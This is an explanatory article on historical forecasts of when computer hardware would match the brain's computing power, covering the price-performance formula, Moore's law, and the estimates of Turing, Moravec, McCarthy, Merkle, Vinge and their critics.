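# Forecasts of consumer computing performance and the compute needed for machine intelligence

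## How a hardware trend is turned into a date for machine intelligence

Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have tried to use the price of computers to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. In this simple calculation, a forecaster estimates how many operations per second a mind requires, finds how many a given sum of money buys today, and extends the historical fall in prices to the year when that sum will buy enough. The sum is often $1,000, roughly the price of a home computer, so the forecast gives the year when an ordinary household could own the hardware for a mind.

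Hardware attracts forecasters because people have measured it for decades. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on computing power as an input to AI, describes computing power as easier to quantify than talent, algorithms or data. Forecasters can still make mistakes with it, several of which involve units.

### Operations, rates and prices

An operation is one elementary step in a computer's work, such as adding two numbers. Older forecasts count in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a single command to the processor, such as fetching data from memory. Work on AI now mostly uses the floating-point operation, or FLOP, an arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to a count of FLOP, so the unit has a legal definition. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as "any mathematical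 operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

MIPS cannot be converted to floating-point speed (FLOPS) at a fixed rate. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, cites a fit in which floating-point speed rose as MIPS to the power of 0.89. On that fit, a machine with 1,000 times the MIPS of an older one has only about 470 times its floating-point speed.

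FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a rate, and confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make in this subject. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, treats the amount as a stock and the rate as a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 86,400 petaFLOP, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

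The distinction matters most for training and inference. Training fits a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, uses the approximation that a language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Training needs about 6, because it adds a pass that works out how to adjust the parameters, and this pass takes twice as much compute as the ordinary one. A model with ten billion parameters therefore needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP to process one token, which takes a fifth of a millisecond on a machine that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s. Training the same model on a trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take that machine nineteen years.

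Regulators count the total compute used in training. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the rule does not address inference. The classic forecasts of brain-like hardware instead state the requirement as a rate, in operations per second, so they cover the compute needed to run an existing mind but leave out the compute needed to produce one.

A chip's peak performance is the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. Manufacturers calculate this rate rather than measure it. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from TOP500, the project that ranks the world's 500 fastest computers, gives the example of an Intel Itanium 2, which runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second and can complete four operations per cycle, for a peak of six billion FLOP/s. TOP500 describes peak performance as a limit that no program will exceed. Real programs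 run slower, partly because the arithmetic units have to wait for data, so a forecaster who uses peak performance where achieved performance is needed will get a date that is too early. One chip can also have several correct peak figures, depending on the length of the numbers it processes. TOP500 counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, while AI programs commonly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which hardware handles faster.

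Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, usually counting only the purchase price and excluding electricity and staff. Doubling time is how long that number takes to double. Sources also give the trend as a yearly percentage or as the time for a tenfold gain. Doubling every 18 months is equivalent to growing 59% a year, or tenfold in five years. Doubling every 30 months is equivalent to growing 32% a year, or tenfold in a little over eight years.

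### The calculation

With these units, the forecast is one line:

**year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(required operations per second ÷ operations per second the budget buys now)**

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings between today's machine and the required one. The forecaster must supply the requirement, the current price-performance, the doubling time and the budget. The denominator is price-performance times budget.

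Suppose that $1,000 buys 10^9 operations per second and that a mind needs 10^14. The machine is too slow by a factor of 100,000, so the performance that $1,000 buys must double about 16.6 times. That takes about 25 years if it doubles every 18 months, or 42 years if it doubles every 30 months. A forecaster starting in 2000 would therefore predict machine intelligence in 2025 or 2042, depending on the doubling time.

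If the estimate of the compute needed to match the brain is wrong by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, the date moves by 3.3 doubling times. That is five years at the faster pace and a little over eight at the slower one. People who disagree widely about the brain can therefore still roughly agree about the date. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) remarked that raising his upper estimate of the brain's requirement tenfold would add only three to five years. Errors in price-performance or in the budget have the same small effect, because all three quantities are part of the same ratio.

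| Required operations per second | Budget | Missing doublings | Years at 18 months | Years at 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $1,000 | 13.3 | 20 | 33 |
| 10^14 | $1,000 | 16.6 | 25 | 42 |
| 10^15 | $1,000 | 19.9 | 30 | 50 |
| 10^17 | $1,000 | 26.6 | 40 | 66 |
| 10^14 | $1 million | 6.6 | 10 | 17 |
| 10^14 | $100 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An error in the doubling time has a larger effect, because the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Changing it from 18 months to 30 delays the date in the example by almost 17 years. At the 18-month pace, a forecaster would have to underestimate the compute needed to match the mind by a factor of about 2,000 to be wrong by as much. The effect grows as the target gets further away, and in the row for 10^17 the two columns are 26 years apart.

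AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses ranges instead of single numbers to estimate when hardware comparable to the brain will cost no more than a human worker. It bases its budget on wages rather than the price of a home computer. At about $100 an hour, around the clock for three years, a person costs as much as $2.6 million of hardware bought at the start. With ranges for the brain's computing power, current hardware prices and annual growth in computing per dollar (16% to 78%), the estimate ran from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. A date in the past means that the hardware is already cheap enough. Both ends of the range use the slowest growth rate, because slower growth puts the date further from the present in either direction. A second calculation, with full probability distributions and a much wider set of estimates for the brain, gave a range from 31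 years in the past to 99 in the future. AI Impacts warned against reading much into the breadth of the intervals because the inputs were vague, but the inputs to single-number forecasts are no less vague.

### Moore's law

Forecasters often take the doubling time from Moore's law, which describes the number of components on a chip rather than computing performance. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but it also makes more chips defective. The best number was then about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the growth to larger chips (a factor of 20), finer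 lines (a factor of 32) and better circuit design (a factor of about 100). The gains from circuit design were running out, so he expected the number to double every two years by the end of the decade. The popular figure of eighteen months appears in neither paper.

In both papers, Moore counted components on a chip, not operations per dollar. How many operations per second those components deliver depends on the clock speed and the design, and the price depends on the market. Moore also expected the number of components to rise faster than the cost of each one fell. He predicted that the design with the lowest cost per component would hold 20 times as many components in 1970 as in 1965, each at a tenth of the cost, which would make the whole chip twice as expensive. Components per chip doubled every year until 1975, but computing power per dollar grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s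 and 1970s, according to figures from the economist William Nordhaus that AI Impacts reviewed. It then grew by about 80% a year from 1980 to the end of the century.

The forecast date also depends on the unit used to measure computing. AI Impacts reports that, in a single collection of processor prices, computing per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years in MIPS and every 7.7 years in FLOP/s, equivalent to doubling times of about 20 and 28 months. Over the 16.6 doublings in the example, the choice of unit alone would shift the date by ten years.

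To resolve the ambiguity, Bostrom proposed keeping the name "Moore's law" but restating it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Forecasters need this version, but it is an extrapolation rather than a law of nature. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes Moore's own prediction as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers treated it as a schedule to keep.

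### Three dates

"Computers match the brain" can refer to three events, which may lie decades apart.

One possible date is the year the world's largest computer reaches the requirement. At the example's prices, $100 million buys 10^14 operations per second in the starting year, so that year is the date, provided that a huge machine costs no more per operation than a small one. But a government laboratory that owns such a machine may well want it for weapons research. Bostrom allowed up to another decade before people working on general AI could use hardware of that class.

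Another date is the year in which a $1,000 computer reaches the requirement, 25 to 42 years later in the example. The two dates rest on the same assumptions about the mind and the hardware trend, and differ only in the budget.

The formula has no term for the year in which a machine becomes intelligent, which is the date most readers care about. To get that date, the forecaster has to add a premise that often goes unstated, that intelligence will follow once the hardware is affordable. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) reconstructs the full argument: inexpensive processing power will exceed the brain's within several decades; given such hardware, somebody will probably develop the software within two more decades; so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010),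 gives thirty years instead of two decades. The hardware date comes from a price series, but the lag is a judgement, and it can change from twenty years to thirty without changing the argument's structure.

According to Sandberg, critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers usually attack this premise, because people can have a fast machine without knowing what to run on it. Sandberg and Shulman looked for evidence that hardware improves AI and found a link that was weak in many fields but real, for instance in chess and computer vision. Software often brought bigger jumps, and a billionfold gain in hardware since 1970 had not made machines comparably more intelligent. Their 2010 assessment is now a poor guide to how much hardware matters. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,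 Risks, and Safeguards*, attributes the rapid progress of recent years to more compute, better algorithms and larger datasets. Hardware therefore contributes a good deal to progress, but we still can't infer from this how many years will separate the affordable machine from the intelligent one.

Machine intelligence could arrive before or after hardware that matches the brain. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* treats the software as tricky to develop, with false starts, and therefore slower to arrive than the hardware. In that case, machines would by then be faster or cheaper than a single mind requires, and the first owner of the software could run many copies at once. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang. Intelligence could also come first if its software were more efficient than the brain's, which AI Impacts notes would make up for weaker hardware. Vinge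 also considered a mind that runs slowly on weaker hardware, though he thought it far-fetched. On the example's $1,000 machine, if it had enough memory, one second of thought would take about 28 hours.

When an early forecast date passes without result, that does not show which input was wrong. Grace (2015) calculated that the hardware to run a brain, on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, already cost about $3 an hour, far less than many people earn. She wrote that "we would already be in the robot revolution" if that estimate, her conversion of it into FLOP and her prices were right, and if hardware mattered a lot more than software. No such revolution was under way in 2015, so at least one of these four assumptions was wrong.

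## 1950 to 1993: the first estimates of the machine a mind would need

The earliest of these forecasts gave a figure for memory but not for speed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the "imitation game", in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell them apart. After five minutes, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly.

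Turing defined storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which equals the number of binary digits (bits) it can hold. His figure of a billion bits is 125 megabytes in modern units. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 bits, so storage had to double 12.6 times in the fifty years he allowed, or once every four years. That is slower than Moore's law. Turing thought that engineering was unlikely to fall short, but he did not extrapolate from any trend.

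Turing derived his figure of 10^9 bits from estimates of the brain's storage, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He preferred the low end, and guessed that most of the storage held visual impressions and only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. He had measured none of this, and he admitted that he had no very convincing arguments of a positive kind for his views.

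He thought that computers were probably fast enough already. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which he counted as a margin of safety. The main problem was writing the program. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it, if they threw nothing away. (That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, roughly the same as his storage estimate.) He hoped for a quicker way, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

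The margin of safety is the weak step in the argument because it compares one component with one nerve cell. A brain has billions of cells working at once, while a computer of the time carried out one instruction after another. If a machine is a thousand times faster than a cell but has to imitate the cells in turn, it can imitate only about a thousand of them at their natural speed.

### A shortfall of a million

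Hans Moravec, a Stanford student working on computer vision, included all the cells in the comparison. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), he argued that AI was making disappointing progress because its computers were about a million times too weak. He compared the field to early aviation, where designers without a strong enough engine had struggled to perfect the wing.

He started with vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million points, and he assumed the eye sends ten pictures a second. From the thickness of the visual cortex, he judged that it had room for about a thousand layers of simple processing, each of which applies one operation, such as detecting edges, to the whole picture. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. The PDP-10, the mainframe in his laboratory, needed 160 seconds for one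 such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced that factor to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

For the whole nervous system, he used information theory. He defined "compute power" as the information in a machine's next change of state divided by the time the change takes. With N equally likely next states and a time t, this is log₂N ÷ t. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions on one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That is 27 bits, or 27 million bits per second. Because many sequences of instructions have the same outcome, he lowered this to at most 10 million. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that could each switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits per second. He called the ratio about a million, though his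 corrected figure for the PDP-10 makes it four million.

This second estimate probably overstates the brain's advantage over the computer. Moravec lowered the computer's score to account for sequences with the same outcome but did not do the same for the neurons, and he assumed that every neuron switches independently at top speed. On the other hand, he treated each neuron as only a switch, which may leave out much of what it does. He conceded that his assumptions could be challenged.

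His price forecast was bolder than his estimate of the brain. According to his chart, the price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950, which means price-performance had doubled every 18 months. He expected the price to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five years after that. The first fall would be faster because manufacturers were about to put processors into stoves, washing machines and cars. In 1976, the parts for a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost $1,000 when bought in bulk, so a million such machines would have cost $1 billion. Under his forecast, the same computing power would cost $1 million in 1986, a price it would not have reached until 1991 at the historical pace.

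He spent much of the essay on how to connect separate computers into one machine. He extended a design by K. E. Batcher for a network that sorts messages by destination. The network's cost per processor grows as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors, so going from a thousand processors to a million only quadruples that cost.

### Ideas or speed

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI research, wrote a reply within three weeks, *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1976). He doubted that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times more powerful. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

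McCarthy's sharpest objection was that if computer vision lacked only speed, somebody should have been able to demonstrate it running slowly. He used his student Moravec's own numbers. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in about 44 hours, and the newer KL-10 could do it in nine. Moravec had already used several times 44 hours of computer time. McCarthy also rejected as "simply false" the essay's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems.

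The slow-motion argument is good, but it only applies to running a program that somebody has already found. Moravec also wanted speed for the search, so that researchers could try competing schemes and learn from the results. At 44 hours per picture, a thousand trials would take five years. McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase, so he accepted much of the practical case for faster machines while denying that they would be enough.

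Moravec and McCarthy also had different tasks in mind. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. A researcher who worked on reasoning therefore had less reason to complain about the hardware. McCarthy worked on common-sense knowledge, and in the 1980s he still regarded understanding it as the key problem of the field. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that hardware can seem sufficient for reasoning, but he thought the same view preposterous for sensing, since eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

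Later progress in robotics gave him some support. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990 and reached 100 MIPS, in expensive workstations, by the mid-1990s. Robots then began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances fast. Moravec was a party to the dispute, and the programs presumably improved over the same years, so his account doesn't show how much of the gain came from faster computers.

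### A supercomputer before 2010, a home computer by 2030

Moravec's forecast for 1986 did not come true. According to him, AI researchers had used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS computer that cost a million dollars in the 1970s cost tens of thousands by the mid-1980s. That was still far above the $1,000 he had quoted for a roughly comparable machine in 1976, so his starting price was probably too low. However, his price covered only parts bought in bulk, while the mid-1980s price was for a complete workstation.

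His book started again from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, compared its edge and motion detection with computer-vision programs that do similar work. Matching the retina would take a billion calculations per second, about the power of a Cray 2, then a leading supercomputer. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got ten trillion (10^13) operations per second for the whole brain, or ten thousand Crays. (In 1998 he scaled by volume instead and raised the figure tenfold.)

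From the historical fall in computing costs, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have the required power before 2010 and a $1,000 home machine would have it by 2030. These figures come from a sentence in the 1988 book that somebody quoted in an online discussion joined by Atkins (1999). Moravec later remembered the home machine as costing $10,000 and arriving in 2020 or 2030.

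In 1991 Moravec gave the pace of improvement as a thousandfold every twenty years, or a doubling every two years. The personal computer's budget is 10,000 times smaller than the supercomputer's, a gap of 13.3 doublings, so at this pace the personal computer should reach the same performance almost 27 years later. A home machine in 2030 then implies a supercomputer in about 2003, which fits "before 2010".

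Since 1976, Moravec had postponed the date for reaching the same price-performance from 1986 to some time before 2010. His 1976 forecast was a million PDP-10s for $1 million. Each PDP-10 executed about a million instructions per second, so this came to about a million instructions per second per dollar. The later forecast, ten trillion operations per second for $10 million, also came to a million per dollar. The whole delay came from the hardware forecast, because the tenfold larger budget cancelled out the tenfold higher estimate for the brain.

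He expected intelligence to follow the hardware fairly closely. The publisher's description of *Mind Children* promises "human equivalence" within forty years, or by 2028, which could mean either a computer as powerful as a brain or a machine as capable as a person. Elsewhere in the book he placed robots with far better reasoning than ours, and about equal perception, half a century away, around 2038. In 1999 the person to whom Atkins was replying noticed that Moravec now predicted human-level machines by 2040, and complained that the forecast had slipped by ten to thirty years in about ten. That complaint compares the new date with the old dates for hardware, and against 2038 the slip is two years. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, criticised the 1988 forecast much later.)

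Moravec based this short lag on an analogy with evolution. *The Universal Robot* predicts robots with a billion operations per second and roughly the brain power of a reptile between 2000 and 2010. Robots that learn like small mammals follow in the next decade, then robots that simulate their surroundings and may be as smart as monkeys, and then robots that reason, between 2030 and 2040. Each stage needs more computing power than the last, but the timetable also requires researchers to find the right programs within about ten years of getting each new class of machine. Moravec offered no calculation to support that ten-year figure.

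### An estimate from the brain's energy

The retina method depends on how well a vision program imitates a piece of nervous tissue. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used physics to avoid that comparison. He divided the energy the brain uses each second by the energy of one basic operation to get an upper limit on its operations per second.

The brain consumes about 25 watts. Merkle rounded this down to 10, since a good part of the energy does no computing. For the basic operation he took one hop of a nerve impulse. Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, called nodes of Ranvier, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each hop discharges a stretch of membrane, which then has to recharge like a capacitor, so the energy follows from the capacitance and the voltage:

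- The membrane at a small node has an area of 30 square microns and a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, which makes 3 × 10^-13 farads.
- The insulated stretch is 500 times longer than the node but has 250 times less capacitance per unit of area. It adds twice the node's capacitance, for a total of 9 × 10^-13 farads.
- The voltage is about 0.11 volts: 60 millivolts across the resting membrane, and the equivalent of another 50 from the higher concentration of sodium outside the cell.
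- The energy of a hop is ½CV² = ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11², or about 5 × 10^-15 joules.
- Ten watts therefore pay for at most 2 × 10^15 hops per second.

A hop only moves a signal, so Merkle had to convert hops into operations at synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. A person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays the signal by about a millisecond, so the signal passes through at most 100 synapses. It probably travels about 100 millimetres in that time, which makes one synapse per millimetre, or one synapse operation per hop. If the signal passes through only ten synapses, the upper limit falls to 2 × 10^14, so this rough conversion errs on the high side.

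He checked the result in two ways. First, he multiplied about 10^15 synapses by ten operations per second each to get 10^16 operations per second, five times the energy figure. Second, he used a version of the retina method to estimate 10^10 additions per second for the retina. Since the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many cells, he scaled this to 10^12 to 10^14 for the whole brain. He concluded that the brain's raw power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

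Moravec's figure is at the bottom of that range. The agreement supports his figure less than it appears to, because the low end is also based on the retina, and only the ceiling of 2 × 10^15 is independent of it. The ceiling also applies to the number of signals the brain can send, not to the arithmetic a computer needs to reproduce them. A computer could need far more than 10^16 steps per second if imitating one synapse operation takes a hundred steps, or far fewer if most signals are redundant. Merkle set no year, but he expected sufficiently powerful hardware soon and pointed to an IBM machine due in 1991 with 10^12 floating-point operations per second. He called the software a major challenge.

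### From hardware to a date for superhuman intelligence

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, after which people would be unable to predict further progress. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cited *Mind Children*. Someone had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

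The essay reports on a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, but gives no estimate of its own for the brain's computing power and no calculation of the dates. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's pace, closing that gap would take about 67 years. Vinge doubted that the pace would last that long, because engineers would need ever smarter machines to help design the next chips, and in that case the singularity might never come.

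Vinge's range is almost the same as the majority's range for the hardware, yet he expected the software to lag behind. If hardware matched the brain as late as 2032, his reasoning would put the intelligent machine later still. The 2030 limit therefore requires either early hardware or one of the other routes he described, such as computer networks that "wake up" or people working in very close connection with computers.

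The dates in the table are for hardware unless the entry names something else.

| Author | Year | Requirement | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | 10^9 bits of storage, at existing speed | None given | About 2000, for the imitation game |
| Moravec | 1976 | A million PDP-10s | $1 million | About 1986 |
| McCarthy | 1976 | Existing computers, better programmed | None given | None given |
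| Moravec | 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| Moravec | 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | $1,000 | By 2030 |
| Merkle | 1989 | 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second | None given | "Soon" |
| Vinge | 1993 | None of his own | None given | 2005 to 2030, for superhuman intelligence |

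## 1998: Moravec's $1,000 brain and Bostrom's range

By 1998 Moravec had ten more years of computer prices to draw on, and a machine had beaten the world chess champion. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, and predicted that home computers would reach this speed before 2030. The economist Robin Hanson and five other readers raised objections in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), published in the same journal, and Moravec replied there.

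### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec again compared the retina with robot-vision programs. The estimate goes as follows:

- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one reports differences in light, over space or time, in its own small patch of the image. One image therefore takes a million edge and motion detections.
- The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
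- A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times larger than the retina. Matching it takes 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the brain, is the shakiest. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons, and he later explained that he switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by those numbers would multiply the retina's 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000, giving a million MIPS, a hundredth of his answer. The volumes are rough too. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but even a full square centimetre of that thickness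 would make the brain only 30,000 times larger.

Sandberg, one of the commentators, thought the retina and brain too different to compare by volume and preferred to count neurons. He put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. But his ratio implies that Moravec's figure is too large, because it makes the brain a smaller multiple of the retina, which would take less computing power to match. Sandberg's separate estimate from the structure of the cortex does come out higher than Moravec's. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons, with each column connected to 1% of the others. That gives 10^14 links, and at 100 signals a second and one instruction per signal, they require 10^16 instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS.

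Moravec answered that volume is the better guide because evolution can produce one large neuron as easily as two small ones, using the same material and energy. He also refused to count signals, since the same number of them can produce very different amounts of finished computation depending on how the circuit is built. He admitted that the retina is atypical and that he didn't know which way this biased the result. His figure for the brain would be too high if the retina evolved unusually dense computation because it has to be thin and transparent, and too low if tissue free of that constraint evolved better designs.

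The method has one advantage over counting parts. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that microtubules, tiny structures inside each neuron, might also compute, which would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from what the whole retina does, so his estimate already included every mechanism that contributes to its output. That reasoning applies to the rest of the brain only to the extent that it resembles the retina.

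Later evidence mildly supports the resemblance between the retina and the rest of the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, saw nothing particularly simplistic about the retina, which probably has a hundred types of cell. He was sympathetic to scaling up from it to get an upper limit for the brain. He expected human-level AI to need less than that, because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent a single variable. Bostrom reported in 2005 that an estimate based on early auditory processing had also come to 10^14 operations per second. But the retina and early auditory processing are both at the edge of the nervous system, and Meister noted that neuroscientists understand the middle much less well.

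Moravec's figure also depends on how closely a program imitates the brain. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at once without imitating each one. In an essay for Edge, he conceded that a finer-grained imitation would need more computing, "maybe a lot". A later review for Open Philanthropy concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough.

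Moravec also estimated the brain's memory. If each of its 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each of its MIPS. Computers had kept about the same ratio of memory to speed throughout their history, because customers who had too much of one bought more of the other. The first Macintosh, in 1984, had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, and it felt fast but could run only small programs. A later model with the same speed and four megabytes felt intolerably slow. Moravec took the matching ratio as support for his estimate of the brain's speed. The support is weak, because he chose one byte per synapse as a convenient round number and mentioned other machines, such as video processors and time-lapse cameras, that depart from the ratio.

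### The Deep Blue check

Moravec tested his figure for the brain against chess. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would need 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS, to search as fast. That is 1/30 of Moravec's figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported the retina estimate.

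Nobody had measured this efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the figure he was testing. If his estimate from the retina had been 10 million MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency would have come out at about 1/3, and if it had been 10 billion, at about 1/3,000. Both sound about as plausible as 1/30. Such efficiencies can vary widely, even by his own numbers. He rated people at less than a millionth of a MIPS in general-purpose calculation, an efficiency below 1 in 10^14.

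The strongest conclusion the match suggests is that a brain has the computing power of at least 3 million MIPS. Even that holds only if Kasparov's way of choosing a move takes as much computation as Deep Blue's search. He plainly wasn't examining 200 million positions a second, so a program that played as he did might need far less computation.

The 3 million also depends on what one counts. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second, nearly 300 times lower. The likely reason is that this figure leaves out the special chess chips, which did most of the work. (Moravec wrote that there were 256 of them. Their designer, Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives 480, but the calculation uses only the positions examined, so the error does no harm.)

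Dan Clemmensen, an engineer among the commentators, drew a bolder conclusion from Deep Blue. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the job of one of its chess chips. An engineer could then add 256 of them to a desktop computer for less than $6,000 and have Deep Blue's power for other tasks too. In that case, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and only the programming was missing. His machine would still have had only 1/30 of the power Moravec listed for the human brain, and each new task would have needed its own circuit design. Moravec agreed that special hardware is sometimes worthwhile, and gave graphics chips as an example, but he expected the advantage to be short-lived. Ordinary processors were already taking over the work of modem chips.

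### The cost curve and the $1,000 threshold

Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The points curve upwards on his logarithmic chart, which means the growth rate itself was increasing. Computing per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

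The early part of the curve is doubtful. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found a gain of perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. Moravec's date doesn't depend on mechanical calculators, but his case for further acceleration partly does, because a century of gradual acceleration would suggest that the trend will continue and a single jump in the 1940s would not. Later price series can't settle the matter because, as AI Impacts points out, several of them take most of their data from Moravec.

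He then had to choose a budget. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and reached a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his target, and he expected their successors to pass that target within a decade. But he didn't expect anyone to use such a machine as an artificial person while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", because its owners needed it for physical simulations that nothing else could do. He thought human-like machines would be worth building only once they were cheaper than people, and he suggested a price of about $1,000 for the "brain".

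Moravec's $1,000 threshold is well below the price at which a machine would undercut a human worker. In his replies, he put the cost of a researcher at $100,000 a year. A $100,000 machine that did the same work would pay for itself in about a year, excluding running costs, and would arrive 6.6 doublings before the $1,000 version.

David Villa, another commentator, doubted that buyers would wait even for that. He thought $20 million would be well spent just to prove that machine intelligence is possible, and that $30 or $40 million might buy a machine smarter than people, which could help build cheaper ones. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions and that nobody with that much money saw enough promise in AI. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War. Since prices were falling exponentially, he was content to work patiently towards AI "around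 2020".

Moravec predicted that the hardware for humanlike robots would arrive in the 2020s "at the present rate". He put the computer available to an individual AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there requires a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. The table shows when performance would reach that level at each of his three doubling times, with the two rival estimates of the brain's computing power for comparison.

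| Requirement | Source of the estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 100 million MIPS | Retina, scaled by volume | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10 billion MIPS | Sandberg's cortical columns | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

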